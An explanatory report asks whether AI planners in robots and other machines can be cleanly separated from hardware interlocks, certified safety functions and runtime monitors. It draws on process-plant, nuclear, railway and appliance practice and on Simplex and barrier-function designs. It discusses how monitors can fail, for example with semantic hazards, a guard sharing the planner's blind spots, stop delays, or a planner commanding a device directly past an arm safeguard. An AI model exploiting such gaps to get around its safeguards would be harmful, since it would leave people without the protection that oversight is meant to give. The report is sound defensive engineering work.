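# Can safety rules, certification and hardware interlocks be separated cleanly from AI software in physical machines?

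## What is being separated, and what would count as a clean separation?

An AI planner is software that turns a goal into a sequence of actions for a machine. It is usually built on a language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Planners now choose actions for robots, vehicles, household appliances and industrial equipment. They sometimes choose wrongly, and a machine that carries out the wrong action can burn, crush or poison somebody.

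On one view, nobody needs to prove the planner safe, because independent hardware, certified control functions and regulation will prevent harm whatever the planner commands. Developers could then improve the planner as quickly as other software without changing the protection around it. To assess this view, we need to know what counts as the planner and what counts as the protection, and we need a definition of "clean" strict enough that a design can fail it.

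### The layers of an AI-driven machine

Take a wheeled home robot with one arm. A vision-language planner directs it, and its owner has just asked it to make tea and warm a meal.

The planner is at the top. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a current planner from Google that follows live video, breaks a task into steps, calls software tools and leaves movement to a lower-level model. For the tea, it might output these steps: find a mug, fill the kettle, switch it on, wait, pour, carry the mug to the table.

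Designers differ over how much freedom to give this layer. In *Pixel* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model picks skills from a fixed library for a robot that drives around and handles objects. A local program checks each reply and looks up the fixed instruction for the chosen skill, so the planner never writes its own instructions. *PAIR* (2026) gives a household planner a wider choice. The software queries the planner every five seconds of simulated time, and the planner may start a new physical subtask, continue the current one, wait, end the episode, or send a software command straight to a household device. If the oven is one of those devices, the robot can turn it on without moving its arm, and a safeguard on the arm would not prevent this.

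Perception uses camera images and other sensor readings to identify and locate what is around the robot, such as a kettle, a mug or a toddler on the floor. Motion control turns an instruction like "pick up the mug" into motor commands. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps images and an instruction directly to movements. Conventional controllers often run below it to keep the robot balanced and limit its force. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) follows a robot with a hot drink through much the same stages and notes that they need not be separate modules.

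A safety function has one purpose, to prevent or limit a specific hazard, such as by stopping a robot arm when a person comes near. Standards, certification and law apply to the machine as a whole. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body shows before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. The law also has a separate category, the safety component, for parts that do protective work. A certificate is evidence that somebody checked those parts in a particular configuration, but it does not do the protective work itself.

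Developers of the models expect these layers to work together. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a vision-language-action model, recommends hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms, along with a reasoning model for semantic hazards and low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force.

### Hazards, risks and ratings

Engineers call protection "functional safety" when it depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. One example is a sensor that cuts power to an overheating motor. Thicker insulation on the motor may guard against the same fire, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to inputs. The field's basic standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508.

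A hazard is a state from which an accident follows if circumstances are unfavourable. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* explains that most of the accident's causes are already in place, and one or two more will bring it about. A full kettle of boiling water at the edge of a counter is a hazard even though it has injured nobody. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. IEC (2022), in a set of slides on the standard, defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, which engineers cannot compute from the machine alone because it depends on the current values of society.

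An interlock is a device or circuit that blocks a hazardous action unless a condition holds, whatever the control software commands. IEC (2004), in its basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. When the cover rises, a circuit cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. Hazard analysis determines what this safety function must do, which here is to stop the blade within one second of the cover rising 5 mm. Risk assessment determines how reliable the function must be, which depends on whether a failure would bruise the operator's hand or amputate it, and on how often anyone lifts the cover. The stopped blade is a safe state, a condition the machine can be put in and left in without causing harm.

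The integrity rating expresses the required dependability. It grades how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, either as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) or, for much machinery, as a performance level (PL). On the 2022 figures from IEC, a SIL 1 function cuts a risk by a factor of between 10 and 100, and each level above that adds another factor of ten, up to 100,000 at SIL 4. The arithmetic is simple:

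accidents per year with protection = accidents per year without protection ÷ risk reduction factor

Suppose an unprotected machine would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 reduces that to one death in about 800 years, without making the accident any less severe.

The rating covers the whole chain the function needs, from the sensor through the logic to the brake. It also has to account for two kinds of failure. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. Systematic failures, such as a software error or a hazard that the specification left out, are in the design from the start or enter it with a later change, and engineers can't predict them from wear rates.

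This is why a planner that stops for people is not yet a rated safety function. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in an earlier model "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The newer planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure people or damage property. The stopping behaviour may well prevent accidents, but without a rating nobody can include a number for it in the sum above.

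### What can go wrong while making tea

The home robot brings at least five hazards into the kitchen:

- Collision: the base runs into someone, or the arm pins a hand against the counter.
- Scald: the robot spills boiling water, drops the mug, or goes on pouring after the mug is full. Hansen and Xu give their planner's average error in finding the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, as 0.96 seconds.
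- Fire: a metal bowl goes into the microwave, a plastic lid stays on the hob, or the meal goes on heating after everyone has forgotten it.
- Wrong food or medicine: the robot serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, or takes a dissolvable tablet for a sweetener.
- Blocked exit: the robot parks, or stops dead, in the only doorway out of the kitchen.

A sensor can measure distance, speed and force, which are much of what matters in a collision. But the robot can serve peanuts slowly, gently and at room temperature and still send an allergic person to hospital. This is a semantic hazard, a harm that depends on what objects, people or instructions are, and not only on force, speed, heat or distance. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line between physical and semantic safety in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, but regard it as a spectrum. The fire hazard supports their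 view, because the hob's heat is physical but whether it is dangerous depends on what somebody has left on it.

### A test for clean separation

In this report, a separation between planner and safeguard is clean if it meets three conditions: independence, sufficiency and freedom to update. This test is the report's own and does not come from a standard or a statute. It applies to one hazard at a time, because a robot may pass it for collisions but fail it for peanut allergies.

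*Independence* means that no failure of the planner can disable or delay the safeguard. A bumper switch that cuts power to the drive motors is independent because it still opens the circuit if the planner crashes, stalls or issues nonsensical commands. A stop routine that only the planner can call does not meet this definition. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner that makes such calls and brings the robot to a safe stop if someone approaches too closely. If the planner misses the person, it will not call the stop routine, even if that routine works perfectly.

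A safety function can lose its independence late in the chain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a stop function in which a light curtain or an emergency-stop button detects the problem, a fail-safe processor evaluates it, and a wireless safety link carries the stop message to a humanoid. Software on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, which has no safety rating, then receives the message and commands the robot's walking policy to come to a balanced halt. The paper therefore does not present the receiving end as certified. If a planner ran on the same computer and took up too much processor time, the stop could come late.

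As the IEC explains in the 2004 guide, the standard allows a machine's control system to carry out safety functions itself, but the control system then counts as safety-related and must be engineered more rigorously at higher integrity levels. If an AI planner carried out safety functions, its language model would have to meet these requirements, which the separation is meant to avoid, and this is a reason to define the separation strictly.

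*Sufficiency* means that the safeguard alone keeps the risk tolerable whatever the planner commands. In the calculation above, the machine would cause one death every ten years without protection, and the safety function reduced that to one every 800 years. If a new planner creates the same danger once a year, the same safety function allows one death every 80 years. So unless someone can establish a maximum for how often the planner errs, the designer has to assume that it will command the dangerous action at every opportunity.

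Instead of a switch, the safeguard may be a runtime monitor, a simple, checkable program that watches an untrusted controller and overrides it before it breaks a safety limit. It may even be another AI model, but Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that models from different sources can share training data and design choices, and so make the same mistakes. If the planner and guard both mistake the tablet for a sweetener, the design fails on sufficiency because the guard was never good enough, even though the planner has not disabled anything.

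*Freedom to update* means that the planner can change without a new safety assessment. The other two conditions do not guarantee this. Even if the safety argument never relied on the planner, the hazard analysis covers only the tasks that somebody foresaw. For example, an update that teaches the robot to deep-fry adds hot oil to a kitchen for which the analysts had considered only a kettle and a microwave. IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, published by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. It traced 20% of them to changes made after commissioning and 44% to the specification. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery without AI planners, but updating a planner could easily lead to both kinds of mistake.

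Other researchers have proposed similar conditions. Kim and colleagues require that a guardrail sit outside the model, that nothing can bypass it, and that engineers can verify and update it separately. Their condition lets engineers update the guardrail freely, whereas the test here concerns freedom to update the planner. Tsai and colleagues assume that the parts of the robot that do the task cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to take a safe action. The first assumption is close to independence, and the second, which they explicitly call an assumption, is a precondition of sufficiency. Both groups are concerned with what the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls "intervention authority", meaning who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. In a clean separation, the safeguard has that authority over the planner's actions,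 and the planner has none over the safeguard's.

### Why engineers want the separation, and why others doubt it

Separation is attractive because foundation models are hard to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes their behaviour as stochastic, opaque and data-driven. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, scales badly to networks of this size, and open-ended tasks often have no full specification to prove. Planners also change often, and a proof about one version establishes little about the next. Zheng and colleagues would rather draw boundaries around the model and prove properties of the simpler parts outside it than make the model the trusted core of the machine. Kim and colleagues add that training a model to behave safely improves its typical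 behaviour but puts no barrier between a bad decision and the motors.

The doubters mostly accept that layers help, but they dispute that the layers can be separated. Sinha and colleagues write that "the safety of bits cannot be separated from the safety of atoms", because a mismatch in timing or representation where two layers meet can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce by itself. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, find that failures in such robots rarely stay in the layer where they began, and conclude that checking components one by one is not enough. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The cord pulls the pitcher off the table, even though a check on the clearance between arm and pitcher passes throughout.

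## How were control and protection kept apart before AI?

Engineers separated control from protection long before language models were used in machines. Conventional control systems can also fail, and in a refinery or a reactor such a failure can kill many people. Designers therefore add a second system that intervenes when the controller makes an error. This separation is strongest in process plants, nuclear reactors, railways and household appliances.

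### Process plants

In a chemical plant running a heat-producing reaction in a closed vessel, the basic process control system reads the pressure and adjusts the flow of reactant. If it lets in too much, the pressure rises and the vessel may burst. A safety instrumented system guards against this with its own pressure sensor, logic solver (the computer or relay circuit that determines when to shut off the flow) and shut-off valve. When the pressure passes a set limit, the logic solver closes the valve, even if the control system is still signalling for more reactant.

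IEC (2003) set out the rules for this arrangement in IEC 61511-1, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, and issued a second edition in 2016. A plant owner who does not want to build the control system to the standard must keep it separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. The two may still exchange operating information. Where one system runs both safety and non-safety functions, IEC counts them as adequately independent only if neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to their software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The condition on programming access matters for a planner that developers keep updating, because it extends the rule from faults in the running software to mistakes made while editing it. After a trip, the safety system must normally hold the plant in its safe state until someone resets it, so the controller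 cannot reopen the valve on its own.

Control and safety systems are kept separate because one fault could otherwise disable both. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, lists reducing common-cause and systematic failures as a reason for separation in its guidance for plant owners buying the two systems as one integrated package. If both systems use the same valve and it jams open, the jam raises the pressure and also stops the safety system from closing the valve. IEC allows such sharing only if the designer first shows by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable.

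IEC also limits how far a designer may trust the control system. Unless its maker has built it to the standard, nobody may assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10<sup>-5</sup> times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Suppose the owner will tolerate one burst vessel in 10,000 years:

required risk reduction = 0.088 failures per year ÷ 0.0001 accidents per year ≈ 880

That requires a SIL 2 function. If the supplier could claim that its controller failed a thousand times less often, the calculation would require no safety function. The limit stops designers from removing protection on the basis of such a claim.

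Sometimes the control system also serves as protection, for instance by shutting off a pump after a fault elsewhere. IEC then allows it a risk reduction factor below 10, and a designer who wants to claim more must build it to the standard. One reason for the limit is that part of the control system may have caused the problem. The later edition keeps this limit and counts the control system at most twice in any one accident scenario, according to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a consultancy in the field. Under this rule, a planner that halts for people could be included in the risk calculation without a rating, but only with a factor below 10, however well it did in tests.

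### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor's control system moves neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core to hold the power steady. If its protection system detects excessive power, it inserts the rods fully to stop the chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the separation between the two systems in Criterion 24 of its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*.

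Criterion 24 allows control and protection to share a component, provided that if it fails or is removed from service, the remaining equipment still meets every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for protection. Suppose the protection system has three neutron detectors and shuts the reactor down when two of them report excessive power, and the control system also uses the signal from one of the three. If that detector sticks at a low reading, the control system withdraws rods to raise the power, and the detector cannot register the excess. The other two can still trigger a shutdown, but only if both work, so the remaining equipment does not meet Criterion 21, which requires that no single failure can defeat the protection. With a fourth detector, the shared one and one other could fail and the remaining two could still shut the reactor down.

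Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power, is disconnected or is exposed to fire. Criterion 25 requires the fuel to stay within its limits after any single malfunction of the systems that control reactivity, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. The designer therefore assumes that the controller will at some point do the wrong thing. Criterion 25 is close to the sufficiency condition but narrower, because it covers only single malfunctions, and a planner with access to several systems could make several mistakes at once.

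The criteria grew out of concern about common-mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way. According to the NRC, its predecessor asked reactor manufacturers in 1969 to examine their designs for such failures, and issued the final criteria in 1971. The introduction to the criteria still lists systematic failures that affect redundant parts at the same time as one of the matters that need more work.

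The NRC does not require separation everywhere, either. Its guidance for non-power facilities, which include research reactors, starts from the principle that most can pose an acceptably small risk without any separation between the protection system and other subsystems. The rule for power reactors may also become more flexible. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would allow deviations from the design criteria without a formal exemption. The proposal's summary includes a revision of Criterion 28, on reactivity limits, but none of Criterion 24. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency wants to send a final rule to its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

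### Railways

Of the older systems, automatic trains are the closest to an AI planner, because their software chooses actions to meet a goal. In Europe, automatic train operation (ATO) receives a timetable and route data, calculates an energy-saving speed profile, and commands the motors and brakes. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises ATO. Trackside equipment sends ETCS limits on how far and how fast the train may go, and its onboard computer checks the train's position and speed against those limits and brakes if necessary.

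The ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) describes ATO as "not a safety critical system". It assigns any safety requirement created by automatic driving to another system, such as ETCS, and allows ATO to drive only where ETCS is guaranteeing safe movement. *ERTMS/ATO* (2023), a specification involving the European Union Agency for Railways, does not let ATO command the emergency brake, so no safety case can depend on ATO making an emergency stop.

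The protection system has authority over the control system. Under the rules in ERA's *Automatic Driving (AD)*, the train accepts traction, braking and door commands from ATO only while ETCS reports that it is in automatic driving mode. This is an interlock in the sense used here, because the protection system determines whether the train accepts ATO's commands. Railway News' *The Umbrella System*, a trade-press explainer, describes train protection as a SIL 4 system that overrides both ATO and the driver.

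The design also allows some freedom to update. The ERTMS Users Group requires ATO components to be interchangeable and built to common interface specifications, so a railway should be able to replace one supplier's automatic driver with another's while ETCS still enforces the same kinds of limit.

But a train can stay within the speed and distance that ETCS allows and still hit a car stuck on a level crossing. The ERA specification covers semi-automated operation, in which a driver stays in the cab and checks that the track ahead is clear. It leaves out the two higher grades, in which no driver sits in the cab. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) examines newer automatic-driving functions and finds that their failures could lead to accidents with multiple deaths, even though train protection independently and completely prevents overspeeding. The analysis takes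 existing barriers into account before determining which integrity level the new functions need. ETCS remains independent, but it is sufficient only for the hazards it was built to cover, so some of the driving software may need its own integrity rating.

### Household appliances

Ovens and fan heaters also separate control from protection, at a much lower price. A thermostat switches the heating element on and off to hold the temperature the user sets. If the thermostat's contacts weld together, the element stays on until a thermal cut-out, a second switch that responds to heat on its own, opens the circuit. Some cut-outs reset, while others melt once and need replacing.

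IEC 60335, the safety standard for household appliances, defines a thermal cut-out as a device whose setting the user cannot alter. In one of its tests for heating appliances, the laboratory short-circuits the thermostat and runs the appliance to check whether it stays safe. As with Criterion 25, the test begins with a controller that has already failed. IEC 60730, which covers the controls themselves, sorts their functions into three classes. Nobody relies on class A functions for safety, class B functions keep an appliance from becoming unsafe, and class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions. A thermostat is typically class A and a cut-out class B. Software that performs a protective function has to meet the requirements for class B or C.

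If the home robot's planner sent an oven a nonsensical temperature, a working cut-out would still stop the oven from overheating. It would not stop the oven from heating a plastic tray at 200°C, because that is an ordinary cooking temperature.

### What the four designs depend on

| Machine | What the protection measures | Safe state | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | Pressure, temperature, level | Feed shut off until someone resets it | Hazards that the analysts missed |
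| Reactor | Neutron flux, coolant temperature and pressure | Rods inserted, cooling running | The same mistake in every channel |
| Train | Speed and position | Stationary | Obstacles on the track |
| Appliance | Temperature at one point | Heater off | What is in or on the appliance |

Each design protects against a short list of hazards that engineers wrote down in advance. An ordinary sensor can measure how close each hazard is, and the machine has a safe state it can enter. The protection also either has its own means of sensing and responding to danger, or the designer has had to justify any parts it shares with the controller.

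Protection depends largely on what the sensor measures. The sensor in the chemical plant measures the pressure in the vessel, which is the dangerous condition itself. It responds in the same way whether the pressure rose because of a wrong command, a jammed valve or a fire next door, so the designer doesn't need to predict the controller's mistakes. The clearance check on the robot that moved the desk lamp lacked this advantage because it measured the distance between arm and pitcher, which is only a proxy for the danger. A household robot can measure contact force in a collision directly, but no comparable gauge exists for a semantic hazard such as a peanut allergy.

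### What a worse controller changes

An AI planner may well make dangerous mistakes far more often than a process controller. Whether the separation still works despite this depends on how the safeguard fails.

Engineers call each occasion on which a safety function has to act a demand. When demands are rare, the calculation is:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

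If the planner issues one dangerous command a year and the safety function fails on one demand in 1,000, we would expect 0.001 accidents a year, or one every 1,000 years. If the planner issues a dangerous command every day, the same formula gives 365 × 0.001, or 0.365 accidents a year, which is more than one every three years. For most hardware, this estimate is far too high.

The error comes from treating 0.001 as a fixed property of the device, like the odds on a die. A relay or a valve usually works every time until it breaks, and then fails every time until somebody repairs it. If it breaks at a rate of λ per hour, and a technician tests it every T hours, a breakage goes unnoticed for half the interval on average:

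probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

With a test once a year, T is 8,760 hours, and a probability of 0.001 corresponds to a λ of about 2.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. When demands come about once a year, the technician often finds the fault before the next dangerous command. Almost every breakage causes an accident when demands come daily, because the next dangerous command arrives within a day. Each breakage causes at most one accident, assuming that someone then repairs the device or takes the machine out of use, so the accident rate cannot exceed the breakage rate of 2.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> × 8,760, or about 0.002 a year. Accidents therefore roughly double when the planner issues dangerous commands 365 times as often.

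This is why IEC 61508 rates a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour once demands come more often than once a year. In the table that IEC gives for process plants, SIL 2 on this scale means between 10<sup>-7</sup> and 10<sup>-6</sup> dangerous failures per hour:

10<sup>-7</sup> × 8,760 ≈ 0.0009 accidents per year

10<sup>-6</sup> × 8,760 ≈ 0.009 accidents per year

If every dangerous failure leads to an accident, that is one accident every 110 to 1,100 years or so. The calculation no longer includes the number of bad commands. For process plants, IEC states explicitly that a designer who takes the rating from the per-hour table may not use the demand rate or the interval between tests to determine it.

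So a worse planner changes what the safeguard must be built for, but it need not break the separation. A designer can assume constant errors and use a safety function rated for them. A yearly test achieves little if a fault can cause an accident the next day, so the function has to detect its own faults and reach the safe state before the next bad command, or have enough redundancy to keep working. A brake meant for one emergency stop a year will wear out sooner if it makes one every day, and the failure rate has to account for that. Process engineers would also be less familiar with such functions, since IEC describes safety functions in continuous operation as rare in their industry and says each should be treated as a special case.

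The result holds only if a working safeguard catches every dangerous command. A camera system that detects people can have no faults and still miss one person in 1,000 because of the lighting or an unusual posture. Repairs cannot prevent these misses, so with one person a day in the robot's path, the figure of 0.365 accidents a year would be about right after all. For a hazard that the safeguard does not measure, such as the plastic tray in the oven, the probability of failure on demand is 1, and the accident rate depends entirely on how often the planner gives a dangerous command.

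## Can a simple monitor keep an untrusted AI controller within safe limits?

A thermal cut-out acts when the temperature passes a fixed limit. This is enough for an oven, which stops heating soon after the power goes off. But a robot heading for a wall needs some distance to stop, and that distance grows with its speed. Its safeguard has to check many times a second whether the robot can still stop in time, and take over before it is too late.

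Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that passes on each command from an untrusted controller unaltered unless the command would put safety at risk. The monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the controller can be a neural network or a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

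On a home robot, the monitor would usually sit below both the AI planner and the model that controls movement, and check speed and steering commands before they reach the motors. The check would then work the same way whichever of the two had made a mistake.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

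In a later paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the two in separate virtual machines and let the fast program rearrange the items on the list but not add, change or delete any. A short checker then goes through the fast program's result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the system uses the slow program's answer. The final list is therefore sorted correctly no matter who wrote the fast program.

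Nobody can check a steering command in quite this way, because there is often no agreed correct answer to compare it with. Sha's solution is to check only whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. The monitor rejects the command if the simple controller might fail to do so, and otherwise accepts it without proof that it is correct. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should fly the aircraft only within limits that the second could handle.

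A Simplex system therefore has three parts. The advanced controller normally operates the machine and may make errors. The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and often it only stops the machine. The switching logic selects which controller operates the machine, and engineers have to verify it too.

### When the monitor has to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but a crash is certain. The monitor must therefore use a smaller set, the recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the machine admissible from then on.

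For a robot approaching a wall, we can write the recoverable set in one line. If the robot is moving at speed v, takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate a, its distance d from the wall must satisfy:

d ≥ v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.30 m before the brakes act and 0.56 m while braking, so it needs about 0.86 m to stop.

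The monitor also has to look one step ahead. Suppose it makes a decision every 0.1 s and the robot is now 0.95 m from the wall. The robot can still stop in time, but if it continues at full speed, it will be 0.80 m away at the next decision, which is too close to stop. So the monitor switches to the fallback if the proposed command could take the machine out of the recoverable set before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one step and switching as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

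Most machines are too complicated for a one-line formula. Engineers can calculate a recoverable set in advance, but the methods that work tend to make it much smaller than it really is, so the monitor intervenes too early. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the safety controller taking over from the predicted state and check that the machine reaches a safe state without breaking a limit on the way. If the model of the machine is uncertain, one simulation is not enough, and the monitor has to compute every state the machine might reach. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this method to autonomous vehicles. Its monitor switches to the safety controller if the region the vehicle could reach overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

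The switching logic must also determine when to return control. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Their version returns control and uses the episode to retrain the neural network that triggered the switch. The network can change while the machine is running without affecting the safety argument, because that argument doesn't rely on the network.

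### Doing without a verified fallback

A Simplex system relies on its fallback controller for safety, but for some machines nobody knows how to write a fallback and prove it safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The advanced controller proposes a command, and an unverified fallback extends it into a short plan that ends in a state where the machine can remain, such as parked at the side of the road for a car. The monitor then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the machine carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the rest of the last plan that passed.

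The proof is short. The machine starts with a safe plan stored, and the monitor replaces the stored plan only with one it has checked, so the machine always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are wrong. But the proof also holds for a monitor that rejects every new plan, and a machine with that monitor would never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem: if the controllers and the monitor all do their jobs well enough, the monitor lets through every command from the advanced controller.

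Simulations tested the design on groups of F-16s whose neural networks were supposed to prevent collisions. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. The monitor, which enforced a limit of 1,500 feet, kept three aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart and 15 aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. A real aircraft would not follow its simulation to within half a foot, so its safety margin would have to come from the limit itself, which is three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

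### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or replaces it. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the controller asked for. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the machine is safely inside its limits and zero at the boundary. The filter allows a command only if h does not fall too fast:

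rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The designer chooses the positive number γ. h is large far from the boundary, so the command may reduce it quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

In the usual notation, the state x of the machine changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is what the machine would do by itself and g is the effect of the command u. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

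minimise ‖u − u<sub>planner</sub>‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ × h(x)

The solution also has to be a command that the motors and brakes can carry out.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall and the command is its speed towards the wall. Then h is d − 0.3, and with γ set to 1 per second, the inequality limits the speed to d − 0.3. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s when the robot is 1.3 m away, the filter reduces this to 1.0 m/s. At 0.8 m the limit is 0.5 m/s. The filter does not change commands below the limit.

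The choice of γ must account for how hard the robot can brake. A robot that follows the limit slows at a rate of γ times its speed, so from 1.5 m/s it needs to brake at 1.5 m/s² when γ is 1. With γ at 2 it would need 3 m/s², but its brakes manage only 2 m/s², so it could not keep to the limit and the inequality would no longer guarantee safety.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several objections to safety filters. With limited actuators or conflicting constraints, the optimisation may have no solution. For some machines it is also hard to guarantee that the computer will find a solution in time, and constructing a valid h for a complicated machine is still an open problem. Jäger and colleagues add that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes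 the controls jerky and wears out the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, credit these filters with smooth corrections. Jäger and colleagues are arguing for Simplex, but for a slow home robot the disagreement probably matters less than whether its designers have found a valid h.

Barrier functions suit commands that vary continuously, such as speed. A planner often chooses from a short list of actions instead, and engineers can then use a shield, which blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state later. To build the shield, they start with a list of the forbidden states and work backwards, adding every state in which no available action reliably avoids the states already listed, until there are none left to add. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a listed state.

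For example, a robot must not run out of power in the hall, where it would block the way out. Each move uses one unit of charge, and the doorway is three moves from the charging dock. If the robot is two moves from the dock with three units left, the shield rules out stepping into the doorway, because the robot would then be three moves from the dock with only two units. The shield can only check states that somebody has defined, so a rule about peanuts would need a state for who is allergic to them.

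### How much room a robot needs

People are harder to avoid than walls because they move. In the 0.95 s the robot takes to stop, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.52 m.

| | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot travels before braking | 0.30 m | 0.06 m |
| Robot travels while braking | 0.56 m | 0.02 m |
| Time until the robot stops | 0.95 s | 0.35 s |
| Person travels in that time | 1.52 m | 0.56 m |
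| Distance needed | 2.38 m | 0.64 m |

The person's movement accounts for most of the distance at both speeds. With the faster robot, every extra 0.1 s of delay adds 0.31 m because the robot and the person approach each other at 3.1 m/s. If the stop had to wait for a planner queried only every five seconds, as in *PAIR*, the delay could add about 15 m.

For robots that slow down or stop as people approach, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a formula that adds three terms to this sum. The first is the intrusion distance, or how far a hand or foot can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds. The other two allow for uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If each term were 10 cm, the slow robot would need 0.94 m.

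Many kitchens and hallways do not have 2.4 m to spare, so a robot that needs that much room would spend much of the day stationary in an occupied kitchen. At 0.3 m/s it could keep moving more often, but would take 20 s to cross a 6 m room instead of 4 s. Even at very low speeds it would need 0.32 m because of the 0.2 s delay, so it would have to stop whenever someone squeezed past it in a corridor. Doubling the braking to 4 m/s² would reduce the faster robot's distance to 1.5 m, but if the robot is carrying tea, harder braking may spill it.

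Designers can relax the assumption that a person may turn and walk straight into the robot at any moment. The robot then gets more done, but the monitor no longer covers that case. Designers can also allow contact and limit its force, which makes sense for an empty gripper but less so for one holding boiling water.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that Simplex was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers safely while the machines were running. They built two Simplex systems in which a neural network and its monitor share one chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides up the chip's processors and memory, keeps the network and the monitor in separate virtual machines, so a crash or an overload on the network's side should not delay the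 monitor. Such a delay was the worry about the humanoid whose unrated onboard computer had to carry out the stop.

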